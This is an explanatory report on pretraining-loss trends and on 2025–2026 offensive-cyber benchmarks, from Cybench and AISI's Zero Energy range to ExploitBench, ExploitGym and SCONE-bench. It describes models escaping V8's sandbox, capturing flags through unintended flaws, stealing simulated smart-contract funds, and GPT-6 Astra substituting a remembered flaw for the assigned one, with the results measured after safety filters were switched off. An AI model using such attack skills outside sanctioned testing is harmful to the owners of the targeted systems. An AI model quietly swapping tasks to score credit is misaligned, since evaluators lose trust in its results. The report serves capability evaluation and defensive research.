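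Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) fits two straight lines to the loss data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At those rates, it fell by more in the nine months to November 2026 than in the previous three years. The factor of seven is uncertain, and other ways of fitting the trend give factors from four to ten, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish technology news site Techkoll.

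Some of the bend may come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the figures may not correct for this. But that change came in 2024, so it can't easily explain a break in 2026. OpenAI also acknowledges that the sample of code is small.

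A more convincing explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of research at once. Mowshowitz sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, which fits this explanation. Anthropic's loss curve, which the company published in December, fits it too. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, and that part of the difference may come from OpenAI's flat stretch before then. Catching up probably explains much of OpenAI's sevenfold change, though Anthropic's smaller acceleration suggests that it isn't the only cause.

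### Should a limit on AI development use perplexity?

Pachocki wants developers to use loss to decide when to slow down. He expects further "transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, and proposes common limits that developers would not cross until they could monitor models better. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November 2026 that developers agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested using Pachocki's measure to set the limits.

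A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on computing power. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member as saying that much recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on computing power would miss those gains, but a limit on loss would register the ones made in pretraining.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss "an excellent research tool" but objects to basing a limit on it. He argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example of what loss misses. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, so a limit based on loss alone would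 have treated them as equals, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell sharply but neither ECI nor MCI showed a matching break. Techkoll describes a possible explanation that three METR researchers offered in a note on 5 December. They suggest that models differ in how effectively they use a long output, for example to reason through a problem, as well as in loss. That skill can raise benchmark scores even if loss hardly changes, and the balance between lower loss and better use of long outputs has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. This is still a hypothesis, and METR reviewed the note less thoroughly than its formal reports, but it fits the example of GPT-4o and o3 well.

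Loss is also hard to compare across developers. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a whole passage, with a total loss of 90. If one tokenizer splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, the losses per token are 0.90 and 0.60, although the models predict the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this. It's harder to find a text that every developer can use and none has trained on. OpenAI and Anthropic measured loss on different data, so their published curves can't be compared directly.

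Kaplan's objections are strong against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". A rule that used both loss and a joined index would have registered o3 through its index score and OpenAI's 2026 pretraining gains through loss. Developers would still need new tests that their best models fail, because without them the index would stop registering improvements like o3's.

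## How quickly have tests of cyber skill been outgrown?

Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, went from mostly unsolved to saturated in about a year and a half. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) took the tasks from four hacking competitions and rated each by how long the first human team took to solve it, from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Hundreds or thousands of teams entered each competition, so these are the times of very fast players.

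The best of the eight models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 7 of the 40 tasks. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes. Because the models failed so many tasks, the researchers also broke each one into smaller questions. Guided by these questions, GPT-4o solved one task that had taken a human team 52 minutes.

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on its own testing, with each major model. It first called Cybench saturated in the card for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. That card gives a pass@1 of 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 79% for Opus 4.5 and 93% for Opus 4.6. These scores cover 37 of the 40 tasks, because infrastructure and timing problems kept Anthropic from running the other three. Given 30 attempts at each task, Opus 4.6 solved all 37.

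Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview solved each of 35 Cybench tasks on all ten attempts. Anthropic now called the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative" about the leading models. It had also found that its grader had marked some correct answers wrong, and its corrected chart puts Opus 4.6 at 100%, up 7 points. Dropping two more tasks could explain only about 5 of those points, so some of the earlier shortfall was probably due to grading errors.

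Cybench's hardest task took humans 136 times as long as the hardest one models could solve unaided in 2024. Covering that range takes about seven doublings in task length, or one every two and a half months, which is much faster than the 4.7-month doubling time AISI estimated for its own cyber tasks. Contamination may explain part of the difference, because the competitions' organisers had published detailed solutions that models trained in 2025 could have seen. The tasks Anthropic left out may also have been among the harder ones.

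Live competitions largely avoid this problem because the tasks are new. Anthropic entered Claude in several during 2025. Claude often finished in the top 25% of competitors but lagged behind the best human teams on the hardest tasks.

### CyberGym: flaws in real software

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,507 flaws from 188 real software projects instead of capture-the-flag tasks, which people design to be solvable. The flaws come from the records of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that automatically tests open-source programs. A model gets a short description of a flaw and the project's unrepaired code, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The attempt succeeds if the input crashes the unrepaired version of the program but not the repaired one. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a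 public report.

The best score in the 2025 paper was 22.0%, by GPT-5 with extended reasoning, which scored 7.7% with reasoning switched off. By April 2026, according to Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.5 had scored 51%, Opus 4.6 67% and Mythos Preview 83%, with one attempt at each task. That left 17 points of headroom, or at most 12 if Epoch AI is right about the test's vague tasks.

CyberGym measures only part of what an attacker needs. An input that crashes a program shows that a flaw exists, but it may be far from a working exploit. Newer benchmarks such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym test for working exploits. CyberGym also gives the model a description of the flaw, which is a large head start. In 2025, models scored far lower when they had to find new flaws without a description. The Decoder's *Reasoning models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 are getting better* reports success rates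 of about 2% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 5% for Sonnet 4.5. With repeated attempts, however, Sonnet 4.5 found new flaws in more than a third of the projects. A model with a low pass@1 can therefore still be useful to attackers and defenders, since both can try again.

### The UK institute's tasks and ranges

AISI has tested models' cyber skills since 2023. It sorts its capture-the-flag tasks into four tiers: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that no model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

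OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did slightly better than Mythos Preview on the expert tasks, according to The Decoder. AISI attributes this to attack skills increasingly emerging as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomous work. If so, developers can make a cyber test obsolete without training models for it.

Each of these tasks tests a skill in isolation. AISI built cyber ranges to test whether a model can combine many steps. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates a network that includes operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview on both. "Zero Energy" is a harder range that AISI reported on in December.

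| Range | Model | Complete solves | Reported (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | April |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | April |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | May |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | May |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, early version | None | April |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | May |
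| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | December |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | December |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | December |

With ten attempts each, the difference between three solves and six could easily be luck. Counting completed steps gives a finer measure, and it let AISI see progress on The Last Ones before any model finished the range. Opus 4.6 never finished it, but completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 22 for the early version of Mythos Preview.

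The early version got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of Cooling Tower's network, so its failure to finish is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. AISI found that the newer version could finish the range, so both of AISI's original ranges had been completed by May.

### The hardest range, beaten on first use

AISI had warned in April that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the strongest models. In response, it built Zero Energy, a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. In the earlier ranges, AISI had deliberately left weaknesses that led to the goal. In Zero Energy, it strengthened the security controls and planted no route, so a model had to find its own.

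AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that both models had solved the Zero Energy cyber range in every completed run. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and had meant it to stay challenging for some time, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Many headlines featured GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, but Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

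Zero Energy's solve rate was saturated the first time AISI used it. The solve rate separates both Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, but it doesn't separate the Astra models from each other. Those two still differ in time and cost, which can keep falling after the solve rate reaches 100%. AISI says GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

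Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably defeat this particular network, but much weaker evidence about other networks, because every run used the same one. The models' behaviour during the runs is more informative. They treated the range as an open research problem, testing hypotheses and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. They can't simply have recognised a planted route, because AISI had not planted one.

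Zero Energy was still easier than a well-defended company network. It had automated security controls, but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. AISI switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, roughly as if they had already broken into part of the network. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting outside the network and starting inside it separately.

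The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. Thesis9 points out that a small network has fewer ways in but is also easier to navigate.

### Finding and repairing flaws

The same skills can help defenders, who need to find flaws before attackers do and then repair them. Zhang, Ji and colleagues, in *BountyBench*, tested attack and defence side by side in 2025. They used 40 flaws in 25 open-source systems, for which outside researchers had earned rewards of between $10 and $30,485. The benchmark has three kinds of task:

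- **Detect:** the model searches a system for a flaw and has to prove that it exists.
- **Exploit:** the model gets details of a known flaw and has to produce an attack that works on the current version but fails on the repaired one.
- **Patch:** the model changes the code so that the attack fails and the software still works.

One of the flaws let a user delete someone else's project because the software never checked who owned it. A successful patch added that check.

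| Agent (2025) | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex CLI | 32.5% | 90% |
| Claude Code | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Three custom-built agents | 40% to 67.5% | 45% to 60% |

Codex CLI and Claude Code, in the first two rows, were better at defence than attack, while the custom agents were about equally good at both. Codex CLI and Claude Code are commercial programming assistants, so writing repairs is close to their normal work. The choice of harness may therefore explain much of the apparent advantage for defenders.

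A newer test, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), combines the stages. It uses 920 real flaws from 139 open-source projects and has two versions. In the repair-only version, the model gets an input that triggers the flaw and a report of the resulting crash. In the end-to-end version, it gets only the code and the tools to build it, and must find a flaw, demonstrate it and repair it. Each attempt was limited to $10 and 90 minutes, except in the last row of the table.

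| Model | Repair only | End to end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending cap | 85.8% | 62.6% |

Finding the flaw is harder than repairing it. The high repair scores are less impressive than they look because the crash report shows the model where to start and the median official repair changes only seven lines in one file. A small fraction of the repairs counted as successful blocked the crash without fixing the underlying fault, so Shi and colleagues recommend that people review repairs before using them.

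GPT-5.4 beat Opus 4.6 by 28 points under the $10 limit, but by only about 3 points when Opus had no spending cap. Opus costs more per token, so the capped scores reflect value for money more than capability.

End-to-end scores have also risen quickly. The best of the slightly older models that Shi and colleagues tested had scored 22.6% on the first 615 tasks. They tested no model as recent as GPT-6 Astra, so there is probably less room for improvement than the table suggests.

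Memorisation could have inflated some of these scores, since the flaws and their repairs are public. Shi and colleagues compared success on flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended, and found no statistically significant difference. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 19.4% of flaws from before and 18.8% from after. For GPT-5.2 the rates were 21.7% and 13.0%. Since even that gap wasn't statistically significant, the comparison can't rule out a real difference of that size.

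Repair tasks can also be made harder. Collinear AI launched a repair benchmark, CWE-bench, in 2026 and reports that the leading model scores below 50%. In one task, three of four leading agents repaired the publicly documented parts of a flaw but missed a newly introduced part, and got no credit. The low scores may therefore partly reflect all-or-nothing marking. Strict marking makes sense here, though, because an incomplete repair may still let an attacker in.

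### What still has headroom

The security company Irregular tries to keep its test hard by using real systems, including phones, databases and online services. *FrontierCyber* explains that the company plants no flaws in them and doesn't tell models where to look. Each challenge specifies the system, the model's starting position and the goal, such as reading a protected file. The system contains a hidden string that the model can obtain only by reaching the goal, so success is easy to verify.

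Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular groups the challenges by predicted difficulty.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

These predictions were not very accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well in the three lower bands, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Nobody knows the solution in advance, so Irregular has to estimate difficulty from features such as the system's complexity and how closely experts have already examined it. The increase from 34 solved challenges to 86 is much better evidence of progress than a model's results in any one band.

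The design also leaves the highest achievable score unknown, because some challenges may have no solution. Nobody can tell from a score of zero on the Elite challenges whether they are just beyond current models or whether some of them are impossible.

FrontierCyber could stay useful longer than a fixed set of old flaws, because its owners can update the systems as manufacturers improve them. But scores from different dates are hard to compare, both because the systems change and because a flaw that was unknown in June may be public by September, which would make the same challenge easier. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time, as it did with these two.

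Irregular's other tests leave less room for improvement. GPT-6 Astra had a 100% success rate on Irregular's short tasks in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. On CyScenarioBench, which has ten long attack scenarios, it averaged 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

A test that no longer separates the leaders can still rank the models behind them. AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 6 to 10 months behind the leaders on its internal cyber tests in 2025. It measured smaller gaps in later tests, but these covered progress only up to February 2026, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

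### Do simulations overstate what models can do?

Most of these tests did not require the model to avoid detection. In a real attack, a mistake may alert a security team, which then shuts the attacker out. AISI's first two ranges had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and Zero Energy had no human or AI team to respond. AISI accepts this limitation, and in April it concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access.

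Irregular's results give the objection some support. On its short evasion tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, even though Astra was much better at finding and exploiting flaws. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In one case study, the model took control of part of a common web browser, but Irregular had turned off a protective layer that would normally have contained the damage.

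The tests can also understate what models can do. AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better harness, a larger budget or help from a skilled person could improve them. But AISI and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that the public version has, so the results measure the model's ability rather than what an ordinary user could get it to do.

While attempting FrontierCyber challenges, GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices, which Irregular is reporting to the organisations responsible. These discoveries show that the skill of finding flaws carries over from simulated companies to real products, but not that a model could use those flaws to carry out a whole attack unnoticed.

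In a study by the research organisation RAND, participants with chatbots from August 2025 and up to eight hours almost never solved the harder capture-the-flag challenges. RAND's later paper, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), reports that Claude Code, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6 in April 2026, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions it was given were simple and required no real knowledge of hacking.

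This comparison is strong evidence that attacks on undefended systems now require much less skill. But as Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge, such tests don't measure how AI helps defenders. They also saw one model save time and money by building on another's earlier work on the target. Testers need to reset the target between attempts, or a later model may get credit for what an earlier one did.

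Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests need active defenders who can detect an attack and respond. Such tests would address the sceptic's main objection, but they are more complex and expensive, and the result depends on the defenders' skill. To compare models fairly, testers would have to give each one equally skilled opponents, but people who had defended the network once would be better prepared the next time.

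## How do the exploit benchmarks of 2026 work, and what did they find?

Three public benchmarks go beyond crashing a program, the task in CyberGym, and test whether a model can make the program run an attacker's code or send the attacker money. In ExploitBench and ExploitGym, the model gets a known flaw that developers have since fixed and must write a working exploit for it. In SCONE-bench, the model must also find the flaw.

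Anthropic had no such test when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that every public exploit benchmark was then too easy to measure what the model could do. By late May, they could report the model's results on all three of the 2026 benchmarks.

| | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | SCONE-bench (2026 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
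| Flaws | 41 | 898 | 12 |
| Software | A browser engine | Ordinary programs, a browser engine, the Linux kernel | Smart contracts |
| What the model gets | A description and the official repair | A description and an input that triggers the flaw | The contract only |
| Score | Steps completed, out of 16 | Tasks solved by using the intended flaw | Simulated dollars stolen |
| Attempts per task | 3 | 1 | 8 |

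### ExploitBench: a ladder of 16 steps

All 41 flaws in *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) come from V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome, Edge and many other programs. Lee and Brumley chose V8 because it is widely used and unusually well defended. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws against the deployed version of V8. The benchmark leaves V8's normal defences on, including a sandbox meant to stop a fault in the engine from spreading to the rest of the program.

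The 16 steps fall into five tiers, and programs check each step. The checks use fresh random values and run in three rounds, so a model can't earn credit by printing the expected answer or reusing a value from an earlier run. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that relied on such fixed values, and none received credit.

The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which a model reached each tier in at least one of three runs.

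| Tier | What the model has to do | Steps | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Run the faulty code | 2 | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| 4 | Trigger the flaw, for example by causing a crash | 3 | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| 3 | Gain some control inside the sandbox | 4 | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| 2 | Gain control outside the sandbox | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
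| 1 (final step) | Run code of its own choice | 2 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the test had stopped at triggering the flaw, Mythos Preview would have led GPT-5.5 by 37 to 27, which looks like an ordinary gap between two generations of models. On the final step, it led by 18 to 0. The intermediate steps also change the order of the other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro triggered fewer flaws than GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, but used more flaws to gain control inside the sandbox.

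Of the eight publicly available models in the study, four could trigger flaws but rarely gained any control inside the sandbox. The other four often gained control there but almost never escaped. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, escaped the sandbox on 21 flaws and went on to run its own code on 18 of them.

The lowest tier is nearly trivial because the official fix shows the model which lines are faulty. Many fixes also come with a test that triggers the flaw, so part of the second-lowest tier may be easier than it looks.

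Cheng and colleagues' headline result is 21 flaws for Mythos Preview and 2 for GPT-5.5, but those numbers come from different kinds of runs. The 21 combines the main runs with a second set, in which the harness nudged the model to wrap up near its limit or to carry on if it stopped early, so it reflects six attempts per flaw rather than three. GPT-5.5 got its 2 only with Codex, OpenAI's own programming tool. Under identical conditions and without nudges, the result was the 18 to 0 in the table, which is also a large gap.

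The nudges had mixed effects. With them, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 8 instead of 16, partly because failed connections to the model ended many more of its runs early. Mythos Preview reached the final step on 16 flaws instead of 18. The Decoder reports that on the public leaderboard, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 steps out of 16 and GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51.

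### Turns, hours and dollars

Lee and Brumley limit each run to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. A time limit would penalise a model whose provider was slow that day, and a spending limit would penalise a model with high prices. The turn limit makes the comparison fairer but expensive. Mythos Preview's runs cost an average of $204 each, or about $25,000 for three runs on each of the 41 flaws.

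Lee and Brumley don't think the public models failed because they ran out of turns. Their best evidence is that unsuccessful runs ended at many different points instead of clustering at the turn limit. They also say that each step up the ladder takes about ten times as many turns as the one before, which would make a larger budget nearly useless. Their own figures don't support the tenfold claim. In its successful runs, Mythos Preview had control inside the sandbox by about turn 60 and ran its own code between turns 110 and 200.

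The 300-turn limit affected a later model's score. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a newer set of 20 V8 flaws, and the model scored 5.5% with that limit. It scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) instead limits time, giving each model two hours per task. GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of the tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. The researchers then reran Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 with six hours per task. Opus 4.6 found about 15 exploits, nearly all of its total, within the first 30 minutes. Mythos Preview was still finding more after two hours, and its total never clearly levelled off.

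A short test can therefore understate the difference between a strong model and a weak one. A 30-minute limit would have shown almost all of Opus 4.6's ability but much less of Mythos Preview's. However, the six-hour runs also gave the model a second attempt at tasks it had failed, which may account for some of the extra successes.

A model can also score low because it gives up early. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes on a task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues read the records of Opus 4.7's runs and found that it often concluded that a flaw was impossible to exploit and stopped. It may have been right about some of the flaws, but its score is a poor guide to what it could do if told to keep trying.

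### ExploitGym: a hidden flag and a judge

ExploitGym is much broader than ExploitBench, with 520 flaws in ordinary programs from 161 open-source projects, 185 in V8, and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model attacks a separate target machine that holds a flag, a secret string generated for that run. The model can read the flag only by running code with privileges it is not supposed to have.

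An attempt counts as a success only if the model gets the flag by exploiting the intended flaw. A judge model with tools reads the whole record of the attempt and decides whether the exploit used that flaw. The last column of the table shows how many of its solved tasks each model could solve again after the researchers switched on standard defences.

| Model | Flags captured | Solved with the intended flaw | Solved again with defences on |
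|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

Mythos Preview captured 69 flags by exploiting a flaw other than the one it was given, and GPT-5.5 captured 90 this way. Usually the model noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the intended one. Less often, it concluded that the intended flaw would not work and searched the program for another. Wang and colleagues treat this as a sign of ability in its own right. It probably is, but the programs are old versions, so a model may already have known about some of their other flaws.

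The number of flags better reflects the threat from attackers, who can use any flaw that gets them in, and the two leading models were almost level on it. A defender who wants to know whether a particular flaw is dangerous needs the stricter count. Mythos Preview led on that count by a margin that chance would rarely produce. It solved 66 tasks that GPT-5.5 did not, while GPT-5.5 solved 29 that Mythos Preview did not.

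Results also differed by type of software, which the total doesn't show. GPT-5.5 solved 22 kernel tasks, Mythos Preview solved 12, and no other model solved more than one. These two models' lead over the rest probably isn't luck, though the ten-task gap between them could be. Wang and colleagues consider success on the kernel tasks an especially good sign of advanced skill, because the kernel's behaviour is hard to predict and an attacker gets little feedback when something goes wrong.

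### Can the judges be trusted?

Two of the researchers independently labelled 59 attempts that had captured a flag, deciding whether each had used the intended flaw. They dropped one because neither could tell, and labelled 30 of the other 58 as using the intended flaw and 28 as not. A judge built on GPT-5.5 matched the human label on all 58, and one built on Claude Opus 4.6 matched it on 56. Both of the Opus judge's mistakes were accepting an exploit that had used an unrelated flaw.

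For most models, both judges scored every captured flag, and people settled the 19 disagreements across 313 attempts. But only the Claude judge, which had been too lenient, scored the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 runs, which Anthropic carried out. If it wrongly accepted unrelated flaws at the rate seen in the human check (2 out of 28), about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes should not have counted. That would not change the ranking, though 28 cases are too few to estimate the error rate precisely.

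Lee and Brumley object to any use of judges because a model's verdict can vary from one reading to the next. Their own checks give the same result every time, but they establish only how far an exploit got, not which flaw it used. In one ExploitBench task, GPT-6 Astra received a flaw and its fix and failed to exploit the flaw. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model then recalled a different flaw from memory and used that to run its own code. ExploitGym's judge is meant to reject this kind of success.

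OpenAI had a similar problem with SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether models can find flaws in browser engines. The public version runs a model's input against repaired copies of the software to identify the flaw it triggered. OpenAI found that this could not reliably identify the cause, so it added an AI model to check. Automatic checks are better at confirming what an exploit achieved than how it worked, so a test that measures both may have to rely partly on judgement.

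### How much do standard defences help?

The main ExploitGym runs had standard defences switched off. These defences long predate the models, but they still stop most of the attacks. When Wang and colleagues switched them on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved, Mythos Preview failed 71% of those it had solved before, and GPT-5.5 failed more than 80%. The other five models had three successes between them.

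The defences may stop slightly fewer exploits than these figures suggest. With the defences on, the researchers repeated only the tasks that a model had already solved, and a model that solves a task half the time will fail about half of its repeats even if nothing changes. To isolate the effect of the defences, the researchers would need to compare these repeats with a second run without defences.

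With defences on, Mythos Preview kept 17 of its 38 successes in V8 but only 25 of its 107 in ordinary programs. Those 17 are 9% of ExploitGym's V8 flaws. On ExploitBench, which also leaves V8's defences on, the same model succeeded on 44%. That figure is higher partly because ExploitBench gives the model the official repair and three attempts, and doesn't impose ExploitGym's two-hour limit. ExploitGym also includes many flaws that automatic testing tools found, which tend to be less serious, and some may be impossible to exploit. So neither percentage measures how often Mythos Preview can exploit browser flaws in general.

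### Refusals and safety filters

A model may also fail a task because it refuses to attempt it. Wang and colleagues tested the models through trusted-access programmes, which switch off the filters around a model for vetted researchers. The model can still refuse, because the programmes don't change what it learned in training. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23.

Refusals probably had little effect on GPT-5.4's score. It solved 6% of the tasks it attempted, so at that rate it would have solved two or three more if it had never refused. In the worst case, it could have solved every task it refused, and its total without refusals would have been 90 instead of 54.

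The filters had a far greater effect. When the researchers switched OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5's successes fell from 120 to zero. The filters blocked 88% of the attempts before the model had used a single tool, and the rest got no further than initial exploration. A score measured without filters can therefore be much higher than what an ordinary customer would get. But the experiment used plain requests and did not test attempts to get past the filters.

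### SCONE-bench: a score in dollars

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out under fixed rules. If the rules have a flaw, a stranger may be able to take the money. Anthropic developed SCONE-bench with MATS, a research training programme. The benchmark tests whether a model can find a flaw in a given contract and steal the funds in a local simulation.

Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 contracts that real thieves had exploited. The thefts were all reported after 1 January 2026, after the training data for all the models ended. Each model had eight attempts at each contract. The researchers converted what the models took into dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft.

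Mythos Preview took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next model, and was the only one to exploit all 12 contracts. The comparison covers only Anthropic's models.

A dollar total is easy to understand and reflects what a thief would care about, but it is a crude measure of skill. One contract can hold more money than several others combined, so a model that breaks 11 of the 12 could still score below one that breaks only the richest. The score also has a ceiling, though it looks open-ended, because each contract holds a limited amount of money. Measured by the number of contracts broken, this version was already saturated when Cheng and colleagues published the results, so a stronger model can improve on them only by taking more money from each contract.

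This makes the reported trend hard to extend. Cheng and colleagues find that simulated revenue has doubled every 0.7 months since Claude Opus 4.5, compared with every 1.1 months before that. At the newer rate, $35 million would grow to about $5 trillion in a year, far more than any such test could contain. Growth on a fixed set of contracts must eventually level off, as the earlier post about SCONE-bench predicted.

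### The latest scores

OpenAI's newer models have since beaten the May results. OpenAI introduced a specialised security model in *GPT‑6 Cyber* on 5 November 2026. The model's ExploitGym score below is OpenAI's figure, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). The other scores come from OpenAI's September announcement of GPT-6 Astra.

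| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | ExploitBench with flaws from June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Cyber | Not given | 48.5% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% | 39.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not given | 30.4% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% | Not given |

ExploitBench has no headroom left on this measure, because Astra scored 100%. The percentages include partial credit. OpenAI takes the best result from five attempts at each of the 41 flaws, and counts running code of the model's choice as completing all 16 steps. A model that ran its own code on 20 flaws and completed 8 steps on each of the other 21 would score 74%, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 78.5% doesn't mean that it fully exploited 78.5% of the flaws. To score 100%, Astra must have reached the final step on all 41, and it did so even at the lowest reasoning effort that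 OpenAI tested.

Memory may have helped, since many of these flaws have been public for years and Astra exploited a different one from memory. But memory can't explain everything models do on this benchmark. In one task, Mythos Preview carried out a plan that Lee had discussed with the author of an earlier exploit and dismissed as too complex. Lee knows of no public information about the technique.

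OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company built the version with newer flaws because of this worry about contamination. That version contains 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra's score fell from 100% to 39%, but contamination can't account for the whole drop. The new version gives credit only for exploits that run code of the attacker's choice, with no partial credit, and requires them to work in official releases of Chrome. Some of the flaws may not allow a full exploit. It is better to compare models on the same flaws, where Astra scored more than three times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol, even using Sol's more generous result of 11.5%.

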